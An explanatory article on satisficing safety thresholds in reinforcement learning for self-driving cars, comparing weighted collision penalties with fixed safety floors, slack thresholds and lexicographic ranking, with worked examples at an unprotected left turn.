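# Satisficing safety thresholds in reinforcement learning for self-driving cars

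## How a driving agent learns to estimate risk

A satisficing safety threshold is a limit on the risk that a self-driving agent, the software that chooses what the car does, may accept. The agent estimates how likely each available action is to end in a collision, treats every action within the limit as safe enough, and then chooses among those by speed, traffic rules or comfort. The idea of a good-enough choice goes back to Herbert Simon, an American social scientist. The agent learns to estimate risk through reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error. Estimating risk is harder than applying the limit, because the agent is not given the risks in advance and may learn them incorrectly.

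In an unprotected left turn, a car turns across oncoming traffic at an intersection with no green arrow to hold that traffic back. The agent can brake and wait, creep forward, or go. Going is fastest and braking is slowest, and the danger of each depends on the gaps between the oncoming cars.

### States, actions and the safety value

Reinforcement learning treats a drive as a series of short time steps. At each step the agent observes a state (its own speed, the distance to the intersection, and the positions and speeds of other cars), chooses an action, and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. Training changes the policy to maximize the total reward over an episode, which is one run from start to finish.

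Li and Czarnecki (2018), in *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built an agent of this kind for a simulated four-way intersection. Its state included the relative speed, position, heading and signals of up to 32 surrounding vehicles. Its nine actions were three strengths of braking, three of acceleration, holding speed, and a lane change to either side. The safety reward was −1 when the car collided and 0 otherwise, though their full version also gave −1 when a collision was less than three seconds away and getting closer. The left-turn example uses only the collision penalty and ends the episode when the car collides, so the agent can receive the penalty only once.

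A car that pulls out too early may not collide for another two seconds, so the reward for the current step is a poor guide to the action. The agent has to add up future rewards as well. It multiplies each one by a discount factor γ, a number below 1, once for every step that the reward lies ahead:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The action-value function, Q, is the average of this sum over all the ways the traffic might develop:

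Q(s, a) = the expected value of G if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on

With the collision reward, Q(s, a) is the safety value of the action. It ranges from −1 (a certain and immediate collision) to 0 (no collision).

A safety value of −0.04 means a 4% chance of a crash only if the crash would happen immediately, because the discount factor γ gives later crashes less weight. Kevin Murphy's book-length overview, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), explains that with steps of 0.1 seconds, γ = 0.95 corresponds to looking about two seconds ahead. A 10% chance of a collision exactly two seconds, or 20 steps, away adds −0.036 to the safety value at γ = 0.95 and −0.082 at γ = 0.99, even though the road is equally dangerous in both cases. Murphy leaves the choice of γ to the designer, who therefore also decides, perhaps unintentionally, how much danger a given safety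 value represents.

The risk of an action also depends on what the agent does afterward. Q-learning, the standard method for learning these values, assumes that the agent takes the best action at every later step. So the safety value of "go" measures the risk of going now and then driving as safely as possible. An agent that also has to reach a destination won't drive that way, and the safety value leaves out the extra risk it accepts later.

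### Learning from collisions

The agent starts with arbitrary estimates of Q and corrects them as it drives. Suppose it takes action a in state s, receives reward r and ends up in state s′. Q-learning then makes this update:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The max is over the actions a′ available in s′. The expression r + γ max Q(s′, a′) is the target, a new estimate of the action's value that includes one step of actual experience. The bracketed term is the gap between the target and the old estimate, and the learning rate η sets how much of that gap the update closes.

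Suppose the agent estimates the safety value of going in heavy traffic at −0.50, with η = 0.1 and γ = 0.99. If it goes and the car collides, the episode ends with no next state, so the target is −1 and the estimate moves a tenth of the way there, to −0.55. If the car instead gets through to a state where the best action has an estimate of −0.02, the target is about −0.02 and the estimate rises to about −0.45. If roughly six attempts in ten end in an immediate collision and the others are nearly harmless, the increases and decreases balance out over many attempts, and the estimate hovers around −0.6.

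A collision lowers the estimated values of earlier actions gradually, over repeated episodes. Murphy illustrates how values spread with a small grid world, where γ = 0.9 and the reward at the goal is 1. In the first episode, only the last move before the goal gains a value, of 1. The move before that gets 0.9 in the second episode, and the one before that gets 0.81 in the third. A collision penalty spreads in the same way, but each update uses the value of the best next action. If the car has pulled halfway out and can still brake safely, the best action there has a value near 0, so the earlier decision to pull out is not penalized. The penalty spreads back only through states where every action is bad. This is reasonable, provided that the agent really would brake.

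While learning, the agent must sometimes try actions other than the one that currently looks best, or it would never find out about them. Commonly, it chooses a random action with some small probability ε and the best-looking one otherwise. If the agent keeps one table entry for each state-action pair, tries every pair infinitely often, and reduces the learning rate at a suitable pace, the estimates converge to the true values.

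A table is hopeless for traffic. With 32 vehicles at continuously varying positions and speeds, the agent will practically never see the same state twice. Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network, Q_θ, where θ stands for the network's adjustable parameters. The network takes in a description of the state and puts out an estimate for each action, including in states that the agent has never met. Training nudges θ so as to reduce the squared error

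( r + γ max Q_θ⁻(s′, a′) − Q_θ(s, a) )²

which is the bracket from the table version, squared. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) applied the method to video games and trained on random samples from a store of past experience, a technique known as experience replay. Replay lets the network use each experience several times and breaks up runs of nearly identical moments. The θ⁻ in the formula refers to a target network, an older copy of Q_θ that the training procedure refreshes only now and then. Without it the network would be chasing a target that shifts with every correction, and the estimates can run off to infinity.

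These techniques make training more stable, but the guarantee that held for the table no longer applies. Li and Czarnecki call the Q functions that such networks learn "empirically very inaccurate".

An agent learns how risky it is to go in heavy traffic by colliding repeatedly, which is a good reason to train it in a simulator. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers about 100 papers that used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, for tasks such as lane keeping, intersections, merging and parking. More than 80% relied on model-free methods, such as Q-learning, which don't use an explicit model of how traffic moves. The review reports that the overwhelming majority of deep reinforcement learning studies on driving stay in simulation. It selected papers by simulator, so its count is weak evidence of what companies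 do with their own fleets. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) similarly reports that many studies validate only in CARLA, others use recorded data or scaled-down vehicles, and few test a simulator-trained policy on a full-size car. One exception is *Simulation Priors for Rapid Adaptation in Model-Based RL for Autonomous Racing* (2026), which describes a full-size race car whose agent started from simulated experience and adapted on small amounts of real driving, the first 11 minutes of it from predefined manoeuvres. Failures became rarer as the real data grew. Without the simulated experience, the car's control became erratic and the researchers ended the run for safety.

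### Safe enough, then quickest

Suppose the agent has learned the true safety values at the left turn. The numbers are invented but follow a typical pattern. Even braking carries some risk, since a driver behind may not stop in time.

| | Brake (slowest) | Creep | Go (fastest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light traffic | −0.01 | −0.02 | −0.04 |
| Heavy traffic | −0.08 | −0.15 | −0.60 |

An agent that only maximised the safety value would correctly brake in heavy traffic. It would also brake in light traffic, because the value of −0.01 for braking is higher than the −0.02 and −0.04 for the other actions. If those values stayed the same, the car would keep braking and never turn. A sensible driver at the same intersection rules out the moves that look dangerous and takes the quickest of the rest, without working out which of them is safest.

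Simon's word for this is satisficing, a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice" that he introduced in 1956. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* describes the "economic man" of traditional economic theory, who has impressively complete knowledge of his situation and can calculate which alternative takes him to the highest attainable point on his scale of preferences. Real people can't do this because, as Econlib's *Herbert Alexander Simon* summarizes his argument, information about the alternatives takes time and money to gather, and the consequences of many decisions are unknowable. So they set an acceptable level and take an option that reaches it.

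The idea carries over quite directly to reinforcement learning. In *Online Regret Bounds for Satisficing in MDPs*, Hajiabolhassan and Ortner study a learner that accepts any policy whose average reward is above a set level (an MDP, or Markov decision process, is a formal model of states, actions and rewards). Driving is one of their examples, since people are usually content with a program that drives as well as a human. They define the learner's regret at each step as zero while its policy is above the level, and as the shortfall while it is below. They prove that, if some policy exceeds the level, the expected total regret stays below a fixed bound however long the learner runs, whereas classic bounds for a learner that must find the best policy grow with time. If no policy exceeds the level, their second algorithm reverts to seeking the best one available.

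But their result has limited relevance to safety at an intersection. The level applies to the average reward of a whole policy, whereas a safety threshold here screens single actions. Their proof also assumes that the learner can get from any state to any other and so can always recover from a mistake, which is a poor assumption for a car that has just collided.

Several actions may meet a safety threshold, so the agent needs a way to choose among them. Li and Czarnecki use lexicographic order, a strict ranking of aims. They rank ruling out impossible lane changes first, then safety, then traffic rules, then comfort and speed. Their agent starts with all nine actions and, for each aim in turn, keeps only those that are good enough. Because each step passes on only a set of admissible actions, some aims need no learning, and in this agent the first and last follow hand-written rules. Li and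 Czarnecki believe that human drivers work in a similar way and put safety first, but they offer this as motivation and cite no study of drivers.

Satisficing and lexicographic order need each other here. Under a strict order with no tolerance, a lower aim counts only when two actions tie exactly on the higher one, and real-valued safety estimates almost never tie. Speed, ranked third or fourth, would have no influence in practice, and the car would never turn. A satisficing threshold treats all actions that are safe enough as tied, so lower aims such as speed can affect the choice between them.

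One way to set the safety threshold is to use a fixed floor, a minimum safety value that stays the same in every state. Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári brought this form into reinforcement learning in 1998. With a floor of −0.05, all three actions are above the floor in light traffic, so they count as equally safe and the agent goes. In heavy traffic no action reaches the floor, so the agent takes the safest action and brakes. This fallback needs no extra rule, because the method replaces each safety value Q with the smaller of Q and the floor, then selects the actions with the highest result. In light traffic every action gets −0.05, so all three tie. In heavy traffic the values are already below the floor and don't change, so braking has the highest value, −0.08.

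The alternative is slack, which limits how far an action's safety value may fall below that of the best available action. With a slack of 0.05, the threshold in light traffic is −0.01 − 0.05 = −0.06. All three actions again meet it, and the agent goes. In heavy traffic the best action is braking, at −0.08, so the threshold drops to −0.13. Only braking is admissible, because creeping falls just short at −0.15 and going falls far short. The agent always has at least one admissible action, because the best action always meets a threshold set relative to its own value.

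The agent brakes in heavy traffic under either rule. Braking is within the limit under the slack rule but breaches it under the floor rule, where the agent still brakes because the other two actions would breach the limit by more.

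## Penalising collisions in a single reward

A floor and a slack both keep the risk of collision separate from speed and comfort. Most research on driving agents adds them together instead, in one reward with a penalty for colliding. In its simplest form,

reward = progress + w × safety reward

The safety reward is the same as before, and w is the penalty weight. If w is 20, a collision cancels out 20 units of progress. A designer who could find the right weight would not need a safety threshold.

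### What a weight can do

A weighted reward is practical because it is a single number, which is all that Q-learning and similar methods need. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) criticize weighted rewards in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, but they acknowledge that adding the requirements together leaves an ordinary problem that standard algorithms can solve.

The trade-offs are also out in the open. At the left turn, suppose that going is worth 1 unit of progress, creeping is worth 0.5 and braking is worth nothing. With w = 20, adding 20 times each safety value gives these totals:

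| | Brake | Creep | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light traffic | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Heavy traffic | −1.6 | −2.5 | −11 |

The agent goes in light traffic and brakes in heavy traffic, just as it did with a floor or a slack. Any weight between about 7.1 and 25 gives the same result. Adding the progress and safety values assumes that both refer to the same later driving. A weight also penalises differences in risk between actions that meet the floor. With a floor of −0.05, the agent prefers an action with a safety value of −0.049 to one at −0.001 if it is even slightly faster. With a weight of 20, the extra risk is equivalent to losing 0.96 units of progress, so the riskier action has to be much faster to be chosen.

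Designers who would prefer to set a limit can often get the same behaviour by choosing a weight. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved that maximizing one reward while keeping others above set limits gives the same set of best trade-offs as maximizing a weighted sum of the rewards. The result holds if the rewards are bounded and at least one policy keeps every constrained reward strictly above its limit.

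The proof relies on randomizing. An agent with a fast policy and a cautious one can choose between them at random before each drive, which gives an average progress and risk between those of the two policies. The graph of the most progress attainable at each level of risk is therefore concave, so a straight line can touch it at any point without crossing it. The slope of that line is the exchange rate between risk and progress, which is the weight on collisions.

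The weight needed depends on how easily the agent can meet the limit. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) proves that if some policy beats the limit by a margin δ, a matching weight exists and is at most 1/δ, with progress and risk both on a scale from 0 to 1. With a limit of 1% and a policy that achieves 0.5%, the weight is at most 200. With a limit of one in a million, the margin can't exceed one in a million, so the upper bound on the weight is at least a million.

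Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, the same four researchers who proved the 2019 result, pointed out a problem two years later. They describe an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and as much of the rest as possible at a point between them. The agent can do this by choosing at random between the available moves, but no fixed weighting of the rewards can ensure that it learns to. If one region gives more reward, the agent never visits the other. The best a weighting can do is reward both regions equally, but then the right policy only ties with wrong ones, and the agent has no reason to divide its time evenly.

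The same thing can happen with a collision penalty. Suppose a fast policy makes 1 unit of progress per trip at a collision risk of 2%, a cautious one makes 0.6 units at 0.2%, and the limit is 1%. The agent would make the most progress within the limit by driving fast on 44% of trips and cautiously on the rest. But with a penalty weight below about 22 it always drives fast, and above that it always drives cautiously. This seems a minor defect for a car, because a weight slightly too high only makes the agent more cautious than the limit requires, and few passengers would want a car that picks its driving style at random.

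A bigger difficulty is that these theorems don't give the weight that matches a given limit. Paternain and colleagues call the relationship "not trivial", and it depends on how traffic responds to the agent, which nobody knows in advance. Some methods adjust the weight during training until the agent meets the limit, but otherwise the designer has to choose it.

### The weights in published rewards

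Designers mostly choose the size of the collision penalty by hand. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found that most of the driving rewards they examined add up terms for aims such as safety, progress and comfort. They object that a plain sum sets no priorities, although strictly speaking the sizes of the terms set them. If a collision earns −10 and arriving earns +1, one collision cancels out ten arrivals, whether or not the designer intended that.

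Other designers give each term an explicit weight, usually by manual tuning. A few infer the weights from recordings of expert drivers, which requires a lot of computation and varied data. Abouelazm and colleagues complain that manual tuning has no intuitive guidelines and that the best weights may change with the context or the manoeuvre. The most common penalty is also crude, since it is the same for a slow bump as for hitting a pedestrian at speed. Some designers make the penalty grow with the square of the car's speed.

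Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, asked researchers how they had chosen their rewards. All eight teams that replied had used trial and error. They trained an agent, looked at how it drove, adjusted the reward and repeated this until they were satisfied. This process doesn't require anyone to decide how much risk is acceptable, and the resulting weight suits one algorithm, after a certain amount of training, in one set of test conditions.

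Knox and colleagues calculated how much risk the published rewards allow. They collected 19 papers, studied ten in detail and could do the calculation for nine. For each reward, they estimated the total for three drives: one in which the car stays parked, one that succeeds, and one that goes well until the car crashes halfway. Under seven of the nine rewards, the crash scored higher than staying parked. For example, Dosovitskiy and colleagues' 2017 reward for the CARLA simulator gives 1 for every metre of progress and has a weight of 0.00002 on collision damage. On a 1 km route, crashing halfway scores about 501 and staying parked scores 0.

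The other two rewards rank the three drives sensibly, so there is a break-even risk at which driving is worth exactly as much as not driving. One of them, by Isele and colleagues (2018), happens to be for turns at an intersection. The agent gets 1 for completing the turn, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every step of 0.2 seconds. Knox and colleagues assume that a successful turn takes four seconds, for a total of 0.8. A crash halfway comes to −10.1, and sitting still until the 20-second time limit comes to −1. If q is the probability of a crash, the break-even point is where

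0.8(1 − q) − 10.1q = −1

which gives q = 1.8/10.9, or about 0.165. Under this reward, attempting the turn is worth more than staying put even if the car crashes almost one time in six. The turn is only about 20 metres long, so this works out at one collision every 0.11 km.

Cai and colleagues' 2019 reward for driving among pedestrians is the strictest of the nine, and it breaks even at one collision every 1.02 km. That collision rate is 2,000 times Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for American 16- and 17-year-olds driving over the legal alcohol limit.

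These figures depend on assumed speeds and route lengths, and one of the seven rewards that favoured the crash was for a racing video game, but a gap of 2,000 leaves a lot of room for error. The break-even point is the crash risk the agent would accept if the only alternative were not to drive. It doesn't predict that an agent trained on Isele and colleagues' reward will crash one time in six, because a penalty of 10 is enough to make the agent take a safe gap when one is available.

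One argument for small collision penalties is that the agent drives badly early in training. If the penalty is very large, staying parked may be the agent's best option, and it may never learn to do anything else. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the agent improves. They also point out that the penalty needed to discourage collisions without stopping the car altogether depends on how well the agent drives, so a penalty that suits a beginner can't be right for a competent driver.

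### When collisions are rare

If the penalties are too small, the obvious remedy is to increase them. Rearranging the break-even equation for the intersection shows that the penalty must be 1.8/q − 0.9 for the break-even crash probability to be q. A break-even probability of one crash in a thousand turns requires a penalty of about 1,800, and one in a million requires about 1.8 million.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) had already found this relationship in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* and showed why it makes learning difficult. They consider a car learning to overtake. A drive without an accident earns a return R between −1 and 1, depending on how smoothly and successfully the car overtakes. A drive with an accident, which has probability p, earns −r.

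A penalty of r for an accident that happens with probability p lowers the average return by pr. If p is 0.001 and r is 100, the reduction is only 0.1, and a reckless policy can make up for it by overtaking more often. For accidents to count for as much as the rest of the return, pr has to be about 1, which means r has to be about 1/p. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call for a penalty much larger than 1/p, so 1/p is a low estimate of what is needed.

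The variance of the return is the average of R² minus the square of the average of R. Accidents alone contribute pr² to the average of R². The average of R can't be further from zero than pr + (1 − p). Therefore

Var(R) ≥ pr² − (pr + 1 − p)²

With r = 1/p, the first term is 1/p and the second is less than 4, so the variance is roughly 1/p or more. For two accident rates, this gives:

| Accident probability p | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
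|---|---|---|
| Penalty r = 1/p | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Minimum variance of the return | 996 | 999,996 |
| Minimum standard deviation | about 32 | about 1,000 |
| Average number of drives per accident | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Drives needed for a standard error of 0.1 in the average return | about 100,000 | about 100 million |

Without accidents, the variance would be at most 1, and 100 drives would be enough for the same precision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest a p of one in a billion, rather than one in a million.

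Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues train their own agent with a policy-gradient method, which uses sampled drives to estimate how a small change in the policy would affect the average return. If the returns are this noisy, the estimates are noisy too, and the agent may well change its policy in the wrong direction. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, such as a typical return, from each result. They argue that this doesn't help enough here, because the baseline is an estimate that depends on the same rare accidents.

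Q-learning has a similar problem. Suppose an action causes an immediate collision one time in a thousand and is otherwise harmless. With a penalty of 1,000, its true value is −1. If the agent's estimate starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1, the estimate stays at 0, which is too optimistic, until the first collision lowers it to −100. It then takes 44 harmless attempts to bring the estimate back above −1. The estimate is nearly always wrong, and the errors are far larger than any difference in progress between two actions. A lower learning rate would make the jumps smaller, but the agent would also learn more slowly.

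Only part of this counts against weights in particular. If the agent learns safety and progress separately, the noise from rare accidents stays out of its estimates of progress. But if the probability of an accident is p per drive, the agent still needs about 1/p drives to see one, so a threshold of one in a million on a learned safety value needs as many drives as a penalty of a million. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues don't recommend learned thresholds either, and conclude that hard safety constraints belong outside the part of the system that learns.

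The argument also assumes that accidents are as rare in training as on the road. But in a simulator, designers can start the agent in dangerous situations as often as they like. At the left turn in heavy traffic, going causes a collision more often than not, and a weight of 20 is more than enough. Designers can also penalize near misses, as Li and Czarnecki did, which gives the agent more to learn from because near misses are much more frequent than accidents. But the designer then has to guess how near misses relate to accidents, as well as what weight to give them.

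### Preferences that no weight can express

Even with unlimited data, some preferences would not correspond to any weight. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if a person's preferences between gambles satisfy four axioms, each outcome has a utility, a single number, such that the person always prefers the gamble with the highest expected utility.

The relevant axiom is Continuity. It requires that, at some probability of dying in a crash, perhaps a very small one, a person is indifferent between certainly arriving late and a gamble in which they either die or arrive on time. The break-even calculation of Knox and colleagues relies on the same axiom.

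*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) replaces the Continuity axiom with one called Safety First. Under this axiom, some outcome is so bad that any chance of it, however small, makes a gamble worse than every safe alternative. A person with this preference would rather be certain of arriving late than accept a one-in-a-trillion chance of dying to arrive on time, but would rather be on time if that chance were exactly zero. No probability of dying makes them indifferent between the two options, so Continuity fails and no single reward can represent their preferences.

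Shakerinava and colleagues prove that, if the other axioms hold and Continuity still applies among the safe outcomes, representing the preference takes exactly two numbers, compared in lexicographic order. The first is an undiscounted safety value, equal to the probability of avoiding the catastrophe minus 1. The second is the expected utility if the catastrophe is avoided.

It seems unlikely that drivers give safety absolute priority. People drive across town for a takeaway, although staying at home would spare them the risk of a crash. They do sometimes refuse to drive in a severe storm, as Knox and colleagues mention, but that suggests a limit on the risk they will accept rather than an absolute priority for safety.

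Regulators don't seem to have safety thresholds for driving. American law lets 16-year-olds drive and forbids drunk driving, which Knox and colleagues use as very rough bounds on the risk that the country accepts. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, which makes a one-in-a-million risk of death worth $11.60. Knox and colleagues propose using this valuation to express the whole driving reward in money. This would give the penalty weight a public justification, which I think is the best answer to the charge that weights are arbitrary.

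Shakerinava and colleagues concede that strict priorities "may be less common in practice" and that a single reward may be enough when the designer knows the environment and it doesn't change. In the left turn, for example, any weight above 50 makes the agent brake in both light and heavy traffic, just as a strict ranking of safety over speed would. The weight only has to be large enough for the smallest difference in risk that the agent will face. The theorem matters when the designer doesn't know how small that difference might be.

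A worse problem than rarity is that a strict ranking accepts long detours for tiny reductions in risk. Shakerinava and colleagues compare the methods using a path that runs past an unsafe region. With a penalty, the best path cuts through part of the region to save distance, while with a strict ranking it goes all the way round. Going round seems reasonable when the detour is short and the region is dangerous, but a strict ranking would also accept a two-hour detour to reduce the risk of a crash from 1.001 in a million to 1 in a million. With learned safety values, a difference that small may be only estimation error, in which case the car would take the detour because of that error.

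A ranking therefore needs a threshold below which differences in safety are ignored. But Abouelazm and colleagues object that Li and Czarnecki's agent needs a manually tuned threshold for each aim, so the designer has replaced one set of numbers with another.

A safety threshold also violates the independence axiom, which a strict ranking satisfies. Under this axiom, a person who prefers A to B should still prefer A when a coin toss might replace either one with the same third option. Suppose the threshold is −0.05, A is fast with a safety value of −0.04, and B is slow with a safety value of −0.01. Both pass, so the agent chooses A. If a fair coin toss might replace either choice with an option at −0.08, A's safety value becomes −0.06, which fails, and B's becomes −0.045, which passes. The agent switches to B, although the third option and its probability are the same in both cases. The 2025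 theorem therefore supports strict rankings but gives no direct support to satisficing thresholds.

The better argument for a threshold is that people can understand it more easily than a weight. Paternain and colleagues remark that stating a limit is often considerably simpler than finding the equivalent weight. Anyone can compare a limit of one collision in so many kilometres with the record of human drivers. A limit on a discounted safety value is harder to interpret, but a designer can convert it into a collision risk over a given period. A weight of 20 means very little until somebody works out which risks a policy trained with it would take.

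## A fixed floor on the safety value, and what learning errors do to it

A fixed floor is the easiest safety threshold to state because it is a single number. It worked at the left turn because the agent knew the true safety values. A real agent has only a neural network's estimates, and an error of a few hundredths can keep the car waiting indefinitely or send it into the path of oncoming traffic.

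### Thresholded lexicographic Q-learning

Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári (1998), in *Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning*, explain their method with a donkey that stands halfway between two plates of food. If it walks to one plate, someone may steal the food from the other. The donkey is hungry but too greedy to risk losing either plate, so it never moves and dies. The remedy is to set a critical amount of food, just enough to stay alive, and give no value to any food beyond it. The donkey then tries to lose as few plates as possible while eating at least the critical amount.

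Later researchers call the method thresholded lexicographic Q-learning. The designer sets a floor τᵢ for each aim i except the last. For every action that the higher aims have left open, the agent calculates the clipped value

Q̂ᵢ(s, a) = min(τᵢ, Qᵢ(s, a))

and passes the actions with the highest clipped value on to the next aim.

The last aim has no floor, so the agent takes the best remaining action. At the left turn in light traffic, all three actions tie on safety. Suppose the next aim is to obey traffic rules, and creeping would leave the car stopped on a crosswalk. The agent rules out creeping, then chooses between braking and going based on speed.

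Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, define the same order for whole lists of values. One list ranks above another if it has the higher clipped value on the first aim where their clipped values differ. The agent's priorities therefore change abruptly at the floor. Below it, the agent would give up any amount of speed to raise its safety value from −0.052 to −0.051. Once the safety value reaches the floor, raising it further has no effect on the ranking.

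Gábor and colleagues tested ranked aims on tic-tac-toe, where the first aim was to win or draw and the second was to finish quickly. The learner with both aims learned a better policy than one with only the first, but the researchers traced the advantage to exploration. Untried moves looked quick, so the learner with both aims tried more of them, and the other learner did about as well once it explored more. The game is a weak test of a floor because its only results are a win, a draw and a loss, so many moves tie even without clipping.

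### The case for a fixed floor

A designer can specify a safety floor before knowing anything about the roads the car will drive on. Tercan and Prabhu compare "I need to get there in 30 minutes" with a demand to arrive at most 20% later than the fastest possible time. A watch is enough to check the first, but checking the second also requires knowing the fastest possible time. Similarly, checking a safety floor doesn't require knowing the best achievable safety value, and the floor means the same thing in a parking lot as on a highway, provided that the discount factor and time step don't change.

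A floor also lets the designer see when the car has no acceptable option. If even braking falls below the floor, as in heavy traffic at the left turn, the car has got into a situation it should have avoided, for example by slowing down earlier or taking another route.

Another benefit is that the designer can change the limits without retraining the agent, as Giuseppi and Pietrabissa (2020) show in *Chance-Constrained Control with Lexicographic Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They tested this on a standard control problem, in which a cart moves along a track to balance a pole hinged to it. The most important limit was on how often the pole could lean more than 0.03 radians (about 1.7 degrees) from vertical. The second was on how often the cart could be more than 10 centimetres from the centre of the track. Within those limits, the agent was to use as little force as possible.

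They trained three deep Q-networks, one for each aim and each without any limit. The agent applied the limits only when it chose an action. These were the results over 100 episodes for each agent:

| Agent | Time outside the two ranges | Average force |
|---|---|---|
| Both limits at 5% | 0.3% and 0.6% | 1.39 newtons |
| Both limits at 15%, same networks | 12.2% and 8.5% | 1.17 newtons |
| One weighted cost, tuned for 5% | 0.5% and 1.3% | 2.54 newtons |

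For the weighted cost, they had to search a grid of weights, and they would have had to train a new network to aim for 15%. They say finer tuning could improve the weighted cost's result, so the difference in force is weak evidence against weights. The saving in training is more convincing because it follows from how the agent works.

The first row also shows that a limit can be a poor guide to what the agent will do. With a limit of 5%, the agent was outside each range less than 1% of the time. Giuseppi and Pietrabissa describe their method as conservative because it is designed to satisfy the limits from every possible starting state, not just on average. They prove that the agent finds the best policy under its ranking, but only if the networks represent the true values exactly. They also warn that deep Q-networks tend to misjudge values in one direction, so the promised probability might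 not hold. Four numbers are enough to describe a cart and pole, far fewer than an intersection with 32 vehicles requires.

### What goes wrong when the agent learns clipped values

Gábor and colleagues apply the floor earlier, while the agent is learning. The agent moves each estimate toward a clipped target:

Q̂(s, a) ← min( τ, r + γ × the average of max Q̂(s′, a′) )

The average is over the possible next states s′, and the max is over the actions that the higher aims allow in s′. Li and Czarnecki raise four objections to using this method with deep networks, and the first three are about the clipping in this formula.

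Their first objection is that the formula treats an inequality as an equality. The correct clipped value of an action is at least as high as the formula's right-hand side, and often higher, because any next-state value above the floor has already been lowered to it. A next state with no risk has a true safety value of 0 but a clipped value of −0.05. The formula counts that −0.05 as real danger and adds it to the risk of the current action.

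Gábor and colleagues acknowledge that their formula gives only a lower bound. A policy that reaches the critical level according to the formula does reach it, but other policies may reach it and appear to fall short, so the agent can miss the best one. Their derivation also assumes that rewards are never negative, an assumption that a collision penalty violates.

The loss is large at the left turn. Suppose that any collision happens immediately, that the car otherwise reaches a state with a risk-free action, and that γ = 0.99. Going in light traffic has a 4% risk, so the formula gives −0.04 + 0.99 × 0.96 × (−0.05), or about −0.088. For the three actions, the results are:

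| Light traffic | Brake | Creep | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| True safety value | −0.01 | −0.02 | −0.04 |
| Value from the clipped formula | −0.059 | −0.069 | −0.088 |

All three actions now have safety values below the floor of −0.05, so the agent brakes. Under these assumptions, an action meets the floor only if its immediate risk is below about 0.05%, a hundredth of the 5% that the floor appears to allow.

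Giving the agent 1 for arriving safely and 0 for everything else avoids negative rewards but causes a different problem, which Tercan and Prabhu found in a small maze. The agent's first aim was to reach a goal, and its second was to avoid bad tiles on the way. With discounting, only the final move into the goal reaches the floor. If the floor is 0.95 and γ is 0.99, the final move's value is clipped to 0.95, so the move before it is worth at most 0.99 × 0.95, or about 0.94. The agent therefore ignores its second aim until the last step. Without discounting, every action from which the goal is still reachable has the same clipped value, so the agent has no reason to go there.

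Tercan and Prabhu count collision avoidance among the aims for which some version of the method has worked, but they base this on only one case study. They propose an alternative that adjusts the policy directly, without learning action values. In the type of maze where the original method fails, the alternative found a policy with a 90% success rate in four of ten training runs.

Li and Czarnecki's second objection is that the agent sees one next state at a time during training, so it clips each target separately and averages the results over many updates. Clipping cuts good outcomes down to the floor and leaves bad outcomes as they are, so the average is too low. With a collision penalty, this extra bias is small at each update. The clipped value of the next state is at most −0.05, and multiplying it by γ gives at most −0.0495, so clipping the target removes at most 0.0005. But each estimate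 depends on the estimates for later states, so small biases can build up over a long drive.

The third objection is that the network has to be extremely accurate. Suppose the car takes a safe action and moves from one safe state to another. The clipped value should be τ in both states. The reward is 0, so the target is the smaller of τ and γ times the network's estimate for the next state. Because τ is negative, multiplying it by γ moves it slightly above the floor, which leaves a little room for error. If the network's estimate is too low by e, the target is still correct as long as

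γ(τ − e) ≥ τ

which rearranges to

e ≤ (1 − 1/γ)τ

With τ = −0.2 and γ = 0.99, the margin is 0.002. If the network's estimate for the next state is −0.201, the target is −0.199 before clipping and −0.2 afterward, which is correct. If the estimate is −0.21, the target is −0.208, and a safe action appears to breach the floor. An estimate that is too high, such as −0.19, does no harm here because clipping brings the target back to −0.2, so the only errors that remain are those that make safe actions look dangerous.

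The margin shrinks as the agent looks further ahead, and it also shrinks as the floor becomes stricter:

| Discount factor γ | Look-ahead with steps of 0.1 seconds | Margin for a floor of −0.2 | Margin for a floor of −0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 second | 0.022 | 0.0056 |
| 0.99 | 10 seconds | 0.002 | 0.0005 |
| 0.999 | 100 seconds | 0.0002 | 0.00005 |

A car at an intersection needs to look more than one second ahead, so the first row is of little use. For the other rows, the network would have to be accurate to within a fraction of a percentage point of collision risk.

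The requirement is somewhat less strict than it looks, because the target uses the network's highest estimate for the next state. The error therefore matters only if the estimates for all the safe actions there are too low. That would be rare if the errors were independent, but the estimates are likely to be wrong together because they all come from the same network and the same description of the traffic.

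All three problems make the safety values too low, and they have the same solution. Li and Czarnecki observe that clipping only serves to make good-enough actions count as equal. The agent can therefore learn ordinary, unclipped safety values and apply the limit when it chooses an action. They use a limit relative to the best action, but a fixed floor also works, as the cart-and-pole example shows. Giuseppi and Pietrabissa also applied their limits when choosing actions instead of training their networks on them, so they could change the limits without retraining.

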